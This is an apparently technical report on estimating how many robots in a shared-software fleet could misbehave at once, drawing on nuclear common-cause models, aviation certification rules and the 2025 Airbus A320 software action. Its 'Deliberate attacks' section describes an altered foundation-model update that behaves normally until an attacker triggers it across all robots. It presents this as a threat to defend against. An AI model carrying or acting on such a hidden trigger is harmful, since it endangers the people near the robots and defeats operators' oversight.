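Maintenance records help more with the makers' layers, if they link incidents that share a cause. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 fault incidents on 22 robots in a working fleet of 96. Computing and network faults started 19 of the incidents, on 18 robots, and hardware faults started nine, on six robots. These totals are not enough to estimate a shock rate, because the 19 incidents could be 19 separate crashes or a few network interruptions that each affected several robots.

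### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve gives, for each number n, how often per year at least n robots misbehave at once. With whole-layer shocks, the analyst adds the rates of all layers that contain at least n robots:

F(n) = sum of μ_i over every layer i with s_i ≥ n

Here μ_i is the layer's shock rate and s_i is its size. For 8,000 robots, only M and P are large enough, so F(8,000) = 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The chance of at least one such event in a year is 1 − e^(−F), or 5.8%.

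| Robots that misbehave at once | Layers large enough | Events per year | Average interval | Chance in any one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or more | All six | 0.71 | 17 months | 51% |
| 3,000 or more | A, B, M, P | 0.46 | 2.2 years | 37% |
| 5,000 or more | A, M, P | 0.26 | 3.8 years | 23% |
| 8,000 or more | M, P | 0.06 | 17 years | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | P | 0.01 | 100 years | 1.0% |

*Illustration: the layered model with whole-layer shocks.*

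Independent failures add an average of 0.7 cases an hour. In a year without a shock, the worst hour usually involves 5 or 6 robots. The curve is flat at 0.71 events a year from about 8 robots up to 2,000, because the smallest layer has 2,000 robots.

Adding the rates ignores the chance that shocks to different layers coincide. Shocks would hit both A's and B's own software in the same clock hour only about once in 220,000 years. If each shock took a week to correct, their effects would overlap about once in 650 years, which is still much rarer than a shock to M or P.

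### What happens if the analyst misses a link

Suppose the analyst does not know that B builds on M, and gives B a separate foundation model with the same rate of 0.05. Only P then seems able to affect 8,000 robots, so the analyst estimates that 8,000 or more will misbehave once in a century (0.01 a year) instead of once in 17 years (0.06 a year).

The rest of the estimate looks normal. Each robot's failure rate, the fleet's average and the frequency of events with at least 5,000 robots are unchanged. Events with at least 3,000 robots become slightly more frequent, at 0.51 a year instead of 0.46, because the analyst has replaced one large shock with two smaller ones. An operator could not find the mistake by checking totals, and would have to ask each maker what its software derives from.

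*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and often adapt the same base models. It recommends measuring how strongly model failures are correlated, and measuring again after every update. Similarly, the NRC's handbook notes in a footnote that machines from different manufacturers do not necessarily have different designs.

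An experiment with language models supports grouping by model instead of by company. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent passed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using two different models reduced this overlap, but choosing them from different vendors did not reduce it further. With different vendors the overlap was still 79%, compared with about 23% if the agents had failed independently at the same rates. Some of the overlap must be cascading failure, because the second agent worked from the first agent's output, so these percentages do not apply to robots that work separately.

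Robots that run different models can also be linked through shared training data. Suppose that M and N both learned from the same set of recorded demonstrations, and that a fifth of each model's shocks come from flaws in those demonstrations. Those shocks would reach all 10,000 robots, and the rate of fleet-wide events would double from 0.01 to 0.02 a year.

### When a shock reaches only part of a layer

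Few shocks will make every robot in a layer misbehave, so the analyst can give each shock an affected fraction, as in the models of large groups. The curve becomes

F(n) = sum of μ_i × P(affected fraction ≥ n/s_i)

over all the layers. The table uses the distribution from the earlier example of shocks of different strength, in which the average affected fraction is 20%. There are two ways to apply it. The analyst can keep the number of shocks, in which case each robot's rate of shared failures falls to a fifth. Or the analyst can keep the robots' failure rate, which requires five times as many shocks.

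| Robots that misbehave at once | Whole layer every time | Part of the layer, same number of shocks | Part of the layer, same failure rate per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 0.71 | 0.52 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 or more | 0.71 | 0.064 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 or more | 0.46 | 0.027 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 or more | 0.26 | 0.0042 | 0.021 |
| 8,000 or more | 0.06 | 0.00016 | 0.0008 |

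*Illustration: events per year in the invented fleet, with an average affected fraction of 20% in the two right-hand columns.*

The right version depends on where the rates came from. If they came from counting incidents, the analyst should keep the number of shocks fixed. If they came from the robots' failure rate and the share of failures with a shared cause, the analyst should keep the failure rate fixed.

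With the failure rate held constant, partial shocks make the largest events much rarer and the moderate ones more common. The fleet would lose 5,000 robots at once every 47 years instead of every four years, but it would lose 100 or more about every five months instead of every 17 months. The all-or-nothing assumption is cautious only for the largest events, as with the beta factor.

The frequency of the largest events depends mostly on how often a shock affects a whole layer. Suppose the number of shocks stays the same, but nine in ten affect part of a layer as above and one in ten affects all of it, as a date fault might. Events with 8,000 or more robots then occur about once in 160 years, compared with once in 6,200 years without the whole-layer shocks. The average affected fraction is easier to estimate from a log, but it hardly matters for events of this size.

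### Evidence from reactors that share a site

The M layer assumes that a fault in M affects A's and B's robots together. The closest nuclear parallel is a cause that disables several machines at one reactor and similar machines at the reactor next door. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that about 10% involved similar components at more than one reactor.

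The NRC staff paper behind the handbook lists ten events that affected more than one reactor, three of them complete failures. The database has separate entries for each reactor, so these ten events account for 28 of the 341 entries (8%). Six of the ten involved strainers, which clog when debris gets into the water that neighboring reactors draw from. The reviewers looked for common-cause events that happened at both reactors close together in time, so they could have missed a cause that made just one pump fail at each reactor.

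The NRC used the ordinary alpha factors for groups that span two reactors until its staff concluded that this overstated the risk. Until better numbers exist, its analysts multiply those factors by 0.1, except α_1, which rises slightly so that the factors still add up to 1. For four diesel generators at two reactors, α_4 falls from 0.00154 to 0.000154, and the chance that a shared cause stops all four from running falls from 46 to 4.6 in a million. For battery chargers and debris that bypasses the strainers, the staff recommend a multiplier of at least 0.2. Under the handbook, analysts are to report the adjustment as a key uncertainty and test how much it changes the result. A study to estimate cross-reactor factors had not produced results when Ma and colleagues wrote in 2026.

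Other NRC staff have used higher values. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes a risk assessment of a site with two nearly identical reactors. The project team set the chance that a common-cause failure at one reactor also occurs at the other to 0.2 in most cases, and to 1 for very large groups, such as some service water components. They chose cautious values because they had few records to estimate from.

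In their results, damage to both reactor cores is about 10% as frequent as damage to a single reactor's core. This share varies widely by cause. It is about 5% or less for each kind of off-site power loss, but 100% for the two strongest classes of earthquake. Earthquakes cause 53% of the accidents that damage both cores.

International records contain more examples of failures linked by design. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Multi-Unit Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) covers 87 events that each involved more than one reactor, drawn from a database that several countries maintain. Identical design was the most common link, and the only one in 40 of the events. Design flaws were the root cause of nearly 60% of the 87, compared with nearly 50% of all events in the database. In 16 cases, the same problem appeared at two to five sites. For example, several pumps received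 unsuitable grease after a manufacturer stopped making the usual kind.

Only nine of the 87 events were complete failures, and four of those came from equipment that the reactors shared, not from similar copies. The agency treats failures up to a year apart as one event, so many of the events would not count as simultaneous under the example fleet's one-hour window.

### Whether to borrow the 0.1

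An analyst could apply the 0.1 to M by assuming that only one in ten of the M shocks that hit one maker's robots also hits the other's. M would then cause 0.045 shocks a year that hit only A's robots, 0.045 that hit only B's, and 0.005 that hit both. Events involving 8,000 or more robots would fall from 0.06 to 0.015 a year.

There are reasons to think this is sensible. The 0.1 figure comes from decades of real events in similar machines under partly separate management, and no one has that much evidence for robots. Some of M's defects will probably remain in only one maker's version, and the two makers' robots will often encounter a trigger at different times.

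But the comparison fails because neighboring reactors have similar pumps that wear at different rates and are repaired separately, while A's and B's robots carry copies of the same learned parameters, possibly with small changes. The handbook rules out the 0.1 for redundant components in a system that several reactors share, and a common foundation model is arguably closer to that case than to two sets of pumps. The review's ten events provide little evidence about design, because debris in the water caused most of them. The assessment of the two-reactor site used 1 for very large groups, and 8,000 robots are a far larger group than any in a reactor.

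An analyst might also accidentally count the same effect twice, by reducing M's affected fraction because few robots meet the trigger and then multiplying by 0.1 for the same reason.

So the analyst should start with a factor of 1 for M and lower it only on evidence about the two makers' actual robots. Replacing 0.1 with the overlap from the invented joint-failure test (50%, with an interval of 34% to 66%) gives 0.035 events a year involving 8,000 or more robots, with a range of 0.027 to 0.043. This estimate is rough because the test used ordinary scenes, and a rare trigger might affect the two versions more similarly or less similarly. The 0.1 can serve as the low end of a sensitivity calculation.

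Another approach is to estimate the overlap from how the groups differ. *A systematic approach to estimate an inter-unit common-cause failure probability* (Soga, Miura and Higo, 2021) proposes this for reactors. It combines existing databases with engineering judgment, because events that affect several reactors at once are rare and the reactors are not all alike. A fleet operator could supply the judgment but would not yet have such a database.

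### What "worst case" can mean

"Worst case" could mean any of several numbers, which range from 5,000 to 10,000 robots for the example fleet.

| Meaning of "worst case" | Whole-layer shocks | Partial shocks, same failure rate per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group connected by shared parts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Level reached once in 10 years on average | 5,000 | about 3,300 |
| Level reached once in 100 years on average | 10,000 | about 6,000 |
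| Worst hour of the year, 90% confidence | 5,000 | about 3,300 |
| Worst hour of the year, 95% confidence | 8,000 | about 4,100 |
| Worst hour of the year, 99% confidence | 8,000 | about 6,000 |
| Average worst hour in the worst 5% of years | 8,400 | about 5,100 |

*Illustration: answers from the invented fleet's layered model.*

Finding the largest connected group requires no probabilities, so it suits an operator who doesn't know the failure rates. The analyst draws a line between any two makers that share a part and counts the robots in the biggest cluster. This count is a ceiling on the damage, but it can be too high for a single cause. If P did not exist, but B and C used the same battery software, then A, B and C would still form a cluster of 10,000. No single part could affect more than 8,000 of those robots, and a larger event would need two faults at once.

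The exceedance curve gives the level reached, on average, once in a stated number of years. A once-in-10-years event has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a given 10 years and about a 10% chance of happening in the first year, though people often misread the term to mean that the event will not happen for 10 years.

The most useful number for staffing is how many robots misbehave in the worst hour of the year, at a given confidence level. With whole-layer shocks, a small change in a shock rate can make this number jump, as it did in the beta-factor model. The 99% level is 8,000 robots if P's shock rate is 0.01 and 10,000 if it is 0.0101. The worst hour in a typical year involves 2,000 robots if each maker's rate is 0.2, but about 6 if it is 0.19.

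The average beyond a level avoids most of the jumping because it changes smoothly with the rates. For the worst 5% of years, the analyst averages the number of robots involved over the 1% of years with a fleet-wide event and the 4% in which the worst event is a shock to M. The average also reflects how bad the rare years are, whereas the 95% level would be 8,000 whether the worst years involved 8,000 robots or 10 million.

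### A limit that needs no dependence model

All these numbers depend on the layers and their rates. A weaker statement holds for any fleet, whatever its robots share:

P(at least n robots misbehave) ≤ (average number that misbehave) / n

This is Markov's inequality. As with the earlier limit on large shared events, it holds because every hour in which at least n robots misbehave adds at least n cases to the total. The example fleet averages one case an hour, so 8,000 or more robots can misbehave at once in at most 1 hour in 8,000, or 1.1 hours a year. For the whole fleet, the limit is 0.88 hours a year, the same figure that a beta factor of 1 gives.

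The limit is tighter if the operator also knows how often pairs of robots misbehave in the same hour. When n robots misbehave at once, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With whole-layer shocks, the example fleet has about 6 million such pairs a year. An event with 8,000 robots produces about 32 million pairs, so such events can happen at most 6/32 ≈ 0.19 times a year.

| Robots that misbehave at once | Layered model | Limit from the average | Limit from pairs |
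|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or more | 0.71 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 or more | 0.26 | 1.8 | 0.48 |
| 8,000 or more | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

*Illustration: events per year in the invented fleet, and the most that could occur given only the average or the number of pairs.*

Limits of this kind are often too loose to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that, without any assumption about dependence, the guaranteed minimum chance that all m components work is zero whenever their average reliability is below 1 − 1/m. For 10,000 robots that threshold is 99.99% per hour, which is the example fleet's reliability. Without further information, the operator could not guarantee even one hour a year without a misbehaving robot.

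More measurements can bring the guaranteed minimum closer to the actual rate. For four AI agents that did the same tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated that all four must succeed together at least 25% of the time, using only the results for single agents and pairs. Adding the results for groups of three raised that minimum to 41%, and the observed rate was 53%.

Both limits would be 30% too low if the operator took the average from a year without any shock. In a fleet where nearly all failures came from rare shocks, the log for such a year could be almost empty and the limits would be worthless. The number of pairs is even more sensitive to the choice of year, because a year without shocks contains almost no pairs.

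### Which inputs matter most

An analyst can find out which assumptions deserve more work by changing them one at a time.

| Change to the model | 2,000 or more | 5,000 or more | 8,000 or more | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Robots' own failures twice as frequent | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Twice as many shocks to A's software | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
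| Twice as many shocks to M | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Twice as many shocks to P | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Analyst misses that B uses M | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A fifth of M's and N's shocks come from shared data | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Shocks reach 20% of a layer on average | 0.064 | 0.0042 | 0.00016 | practically 0 |

*Illustration: events per year in the invented fleet, with the number of shocks held constant in the last row.*

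The reliability of individual robots, which makers know best, has no effect on large events. The affected fraction has the largest effect and changes the 8,000 figure by a factor of almost 400. The map of who uses which part has the second-largest effect and is the easiest to correct, because makers already know which parts they use. Doubling a shock rate at most doubles a figure. The time window can matter as much as the affected fraction when robots encounter a trigger at different times.

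### How to report the estimate

People can't act on a single number unless they know how it is defined. For the example fleet, a usable statement might read as follows. With the software versions installed today, there is about a 6% chance per year that at least 8,000 of the 10,000 robots start acting wrongly in the same hour. If the shock rates for M and P are both up to three times too high or too low, the chance is between 2% and 16%. This assumes that each shock reaches every robot in its layer. The layer sizes come from the makers' records, and the shock rates are judgments.

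The statement should come with the whole exceedance curve, so that readers who care about 100 robots can find the figure for that number, and with separate curves for stops and dangerous actions. It should also list the layers and the evidence for each link, including links that the makers could not confirm.

Ranges for the rates also affect the main estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks P's shock rate could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1 a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. The median is 0.01, but the mean is about 0.02 because the high values pull it up. Using the mean instead of the median raises the 99% worst hour from 8,000 robots to 10,000.

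Confidence intervals don't account for the error from choosing the wrong model. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components and fitted a standard model of dependence that matched every single and paired failure rate but was wrong about all three together. The model's 95% lower limit on reliability was correct in 36% of the runs with 250 trials and in 1% of those with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around a wrong estimate. A fleet operator should therefore calculate the curve under at least two assumptions about the affected fraction, report both, and repeat the calculation whenever a maker changes its foundation model.

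## Decide when a probability should not be used

The example fleet's exceedance curve depends on shock rates that someone had to estimate by judgment. Aviation regulators also use probabilities, but for the worst outcomes they require manufacturers to show both that the estimated probability is low and that no single failure can cause the outcome.

### The single-failure rule

A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires that every such condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advises manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability".

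The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. The failures of two pumps with the same design flaw therefore count as one failure. A reactor analyst would give the loss of both pumps a probability, such as the 0.00005 from the beta-factor example, and add it to the plant's total risk. If losing both pumps would bring down an airplane, the manufacturer cannot rely on a small beta and has to show that the pumps are independent or change the design.

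The FAA allows an exception when any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that a failure simply would not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that case. An earlier edition of the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), stated more bluntly that long service without the failure "can never be enough".

### One in a billion per flight hour

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all airplanes of a type. In calculations, the FAA takes it to mean a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

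The figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to the airplane's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an airplane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each one per billion flight hours.

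The limit of one in a billion per flight hour is a rough allowance, and today's fleets are much larger than when it was set. If 6,000 airplanes each flew 3,000 hours a year, and all 100 conditions occurred exactly at the limit, there would be an average of 1.8 catastrophes a year. The FAA has kept the limit because airplanes designed under the combined rules have been acceptably safe in service. It applies the limit only to "statistically controllable" hazards, and does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

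A rate per flight hour also does not measure how many machines fail together. If each robot in the example fleet acted dangerously once in a billion hours, the fleet would meet the target whether one robot failed this way every 11 years or all 10,000 did so together once in 114,000 years. The aviation rules protect each airplane from its own failures, so an operator who applies them to robots has to add a limit on how many robots one cause may affect.

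### Three searches for shared causes

Fault trees for airplanes also multiply failure probabilities, so manufacturers have to check that the failures are independent. The FAA divides this work into three studies and refers manufacturers to the industry guidelines ARP4761 for the methods. The current edition is SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023).

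| Study | What engineers look for in an airplane | What an operator could look for in a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Systems in the same part of the airplane that could damage or interfere with each other, and maintenance errors there | Robots at one site that share chargers, a wireless network or a maintenance crew |
| Particular risk analysis | Outside events such as fire, lightning, a bird strike or a burst tire | Power cuts, network outages, clock changes |
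| Common mode analysis | Errors in design, manufacture, installation or maintenance that could defeat assumed independence | Shared foundation models, perception components, training data and update tools |

*The right-hand column is a transfer from aviation practice.*

Engineers do this work mainly by inspecting the design and the airplane. *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014), by engineers at the aircraft maker Saab, explains that most safety analyses start from system diagrams, which do not adequately show how tightly equipment is packed into the airframe. Two systems that are separate on the diagram can run through the same cramped space.

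A fleet operator could do the same for every multiplication in the fleet model. If the analyst multiplies the chance that M fails by the chance that a safety monitor fails, someone should check whether the monitor gets its scene data from P, or shares an update server or training data with M. This check needs no failure records and could find a missed link like the one between B and M.

### Why design errors get a level

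The FAA does not count design errors as failures, although they can cause failures. Engineers can test every state of a simple system and correct the errors they find, but complex systems have too many states for that. The FAA's 1988 guidance called it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing.

Manufacturers instead use development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. The process is more rigorous when a failure would have worse consequences. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes this process under DO-178B, the software guidelines of the time. Software whose failure could be catastrophic was Level A and had to meet all 66 objectives for planning, reviews, testing and record keeping. Level B had 65 objectives, Level C had 57 and Level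 D had 28.

Rushby points out that the tolerable failure rate falls a hundredfold from one severity class to the next, but a higher assurance level only adds evidence that the software is correct, and it is unclear how that evidence implies a lower failure rate. Rushby attributes the system's success partly to careful accident investigation, experienced companies and slow change between generations of aircraft. When Rushby wrote, no passenger airliner crash had been attributed to software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes came later, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor.

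Applying these levels to a foundation model would be difficult. DO-178B requires developers to trace requirements to code and tests. A robot maker can do that for the program that runs the model, but the robot's behavior depends on billions of learned parameters that nobody wrote to meet a particular requirement.

### Where aerospace uses beta and alpha factors

Spaceflight analysts do use the reactor models. NASA's Constellation program required alpha factors. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, an abstract by Hark and colleagues, reports that risk assessments at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center use generic data from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that failure data are limited, especially for launch vehicles. Warren (2010), at Lockheed Martin Space Systems, proposed a simpler version of the alpha-factor method for space risk assessments. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*,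 a set of course slides, gives the example of two valves on redundant lines with the same design, duty cycle and environment, and refers students to the agency's procedures guide for probabilistic risk assessment.

Airliner certification does not rely on either factor. A manufacturer has to establish that failures are independent, rather than estimate how often they are not, as a beta factor does. An analyst who cites "aerospace practice" to support a beta for a robot fleet should therefore say that the practice comes from spaceflight and that some of the numbers came from reactors.

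### The Airbus A320 action of November 2025

A shared software fault affected thousands of airliners in 2025. On October 30, an Airbus A320 descended without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) links the event to a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), the autopilot stayed engaged and the loss of altitude was brief and limited. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the airplane's pitch and roll, as a possible contributing factor.

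On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that this could affect a "significant number" of A320-family airplanes in service. News reports put the number at about 6,000, more than half of the global fleet according to Aviation News' *Airbus Calls for Urgent Safety Measures After Solar Radiation Risk Found* (2025).

The latent fault was in a combination of hardware and software. AeroMorning reports that it affected ELAC B hardware running software version L104, but not ELAC B with earlier software or the newer ELAC E. An inventory of hardware alone would have included airplanes without the fault. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, contributors to a system-safety mailing list discussed why software would matter when radiation flips bits at random. One suggested that a condition in the new program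 could be more sensitive to a flipped bit than its predecessors.

EASA issued an emergency order the same day, effective November 29. Operators had to replace or modify each affected computer before the next flight so that it ran the earlier L103+ version. An airplane could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. In April 2026, EASA proposed a revised order that kept these requirements, clarified which computers were affected, and allowed later approved replacements.

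EASA and Airbus describe one airplane that misbehaved, out of 6,000 that could have been affected (about 0.017%). EASA justified the order by the worst case, in which an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the airplane's structural limits, and cited no failure rate.

A rate would have been of little use. If the 6,000 airplanes had flown eight hours a day for a year with the faulty combination, they would have accumulated 17.5 million flight hours. One event in that time gives an estimate of about 6 per 100 million flight hours, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 32, a more than 200-fold range. The average would also be a poor guide to the risk during a solar storm, when many airplanes could encounter the trigger within hours.

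The action also shows that a precaution can stop far more machines than the fault does. In the layered model with partial shocks and an unchanged number of shocks, 8,000 or more robots misbehave together once in 6,200 years. But if the makers stopped every robot with the faulty part after each shock to M or P, at least 8,000 robots would stop about once in 17 years. An operator should include these precautionary stops in the exceedance curve for stops. The stops are shorter if an earlier version is ready to install, as it was for Airbus.

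### The argument over rates for design errors

Critics object that no data support a failure rate for a design error. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a post to the same mailing list, Spriggs (2015) notes that the severity of the risk, not a failure rate, determines the DO-178 requirements. Mike Ellims, to whom Spriggs was replying, recalls a discussion with heads of FAA certification, who did not believe anyone could reliably calculate a failure rate for software.

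A fleet's size can make such a rate look better supported than it is. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without one. Ten thousand robots running continuously would work that many hours in 34 years. But for a trigger that reaches all of them at once, hours worked in parallel count only once, so the demonstration would take about 340,000 years. Pooling records from several fleets has the same problem.

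There is still a good case for using the numbers to rank risks. In the layered model, shocks to A's software cause 1,000 robot failures a year, shocks to M cause 400, and shocks to P cause 100. If each rate could be three times too high or too low, A's software still causes more failures than P (at least 333 against at most 300), so an operator could put A's release testing ahead of P's. M, however, might cause more failures than A's software. Building the model is also useful because the analyst has to ask which robots share which parts. The results are much less reliable as evidence that a fleet is safe enough.

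Rushby describes a way to connect evidence of correctness to a failure rate, which other researchers proposed. Perfect software, in this sense, would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability that it is, and more thorough development should raise that probability. Since perfect software never fails,

P(failure) = P(not perfect) × P(failure, given that it is not perfect)

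The argument suits a small program with a narrow job, such as one that cuts power to a robot that exceeds a speed limit. It is little help for a learned policy that has failed 40 of 1,000 test scenarios, because P(not perfect) is then 1 and the estimate depends entirely on how often the robots encounter inputs that make the policy fail.

Past use is another possible source of evidence. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study for the FAA by engineers at Thales Avionics, proposes tests for when operating records can replace some of the usual development evidence. An assessor asks how critical, complex and innovative the product is, and whether its inputs, installation and surroundings match those in the records. An unfavorable answer is a reason to reconsider using the records. The engineers found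 that, under the current approach, most paths through the questions lead the assessor to discard the service history.

### Newly released models

A newly released model has little or no service history, and its predecessor's records may not apply. Suppose a supplier has issued 20 releases without a mass failure. If each release had the same chance of causing one, that chance could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, or 0.7 mass failures a year at five releases a year. The layered model assumed 0.05 for M. The 14% figure is too low if a new design or new training data make the next release riskier than the first 20.

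When data on a new system are lacking, the FAA allows manufacturers to build extra caution into the analysis or design, then relax it as service records accumulate. A fleet operator could similarly start with a beta of 1 and install the release on 100 robots. New faults in the release could then directly affect at most 100 robots. The operator can add robots as the release builds a good service record, but a fault triggered by a date could remain hidden until all 8,000 robots have the release.

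### Deliberate attacks

Probabilities are least useful when someone causes the failure on purpose. The FAA's definition of an external event leaves out sabotage, and SAE International notes that ARP4761A does not cover security threats. Aviation handles them under separate security standards.

The models assume that triggers occur independently of how many robots are exposed. But an attacker who has altered an update to M can wait until all 8,000 robots have installed it, choose an hour when few technicians are on duty, and trigger the fault everywhere at once. A staged release does not help if the altered model behaves normally until then.

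An attacker can also combine layers. In the layered model, shocks hit the software of makers A and B in the same hour only about once in 220,000 years. Someone who has stolen the credentials for both makers' update systems could affect their 8,000 robots in one hour, even if the makers shared no model.

For attacks, the prudent count is therefore every robot the attacker could reach. That group may not match any layer in the failure model, because it depends on who can sign updates, which robots accept commands from the same server, and which passwords open several systems. If one stolen account can send commands to all three makers' robots, the count is 10,000. Operators can reduce that number by separating the accounts and update systems, without having to estimate how often someone will attempt an attack.

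### Assume that the whole group fails

Several aviation rules start by assuming that a failure has happened. If all engines fail at any point in the flight, the airplane must remain controllable and able to make a landing or a ditching, and the rule sets no probability below which a manufacturer may ignore this case. After a jam in a flight control, the airplane must be able to continue and land safely, and the combined probability of any further failures that would prevent this must be no more than 1 in 1,000. For a thrust reverser meant only for use on the ground, the manufacturer must either show that the airplane would survive a reversal in flight, or assume that it would not and meet the full requirements for a catastrophic condition.

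An operator can use the same approach for each shared part:

1. Assume that every robot with that part acts dangerously in the same hour.
2. List the protections that do not depend on the part, and check their independence with a common mode analysis.
3. Work out how much harm remains, including the harm from stopping the robots.
4. If that is too much, add protection or reduce the number of robots that share the part.

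Suppose a fault in M makes all 8,000 of A's and B's robots exceed their speed limits. Each robot has a simple hardware limiter that should cut its power, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the limiters fail independently, about eight robots keep moving, with a 99% chance of no more than 15. The operator then has to show that people at any site can stay clear of a few uncontrolled robots until someone stops them.

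The other 7,990 or so robots have stopped. If restarting each one takes a technician 10 minutes, 50 technicians need about 27 hours of continuous work. That may be tolerable in a warehouse, but not if the robots are blocking roads or fire exits, or lose their grip on heavy loads when the power goes off. In those cases the limiter has to bring each robot to a safe position before stopping it, which makes the limiter more complex and harder to keep separate from M and P.

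Assuming the worst can also be expensive, because the operator then treats a fault that might occur once a century like one expected next year. An operator with a limited budget still needs rough rates to decide which group to protect first.

The reactor models suit the limiter because it is simple hardware that technicians can test, and similar devices have long failure records. If 5% of limiter failures came from causes that disable all the limiters at once, the chance of losing all 8,000 when M fails would be 0.00005. With M shocks once in 20 years, that would happen about once in 400,000 years. This estimate covers only hardware failures. If the limiters also ran a shared program, the operator would have to examine that program for design errors and assume that it could fail in every robot.
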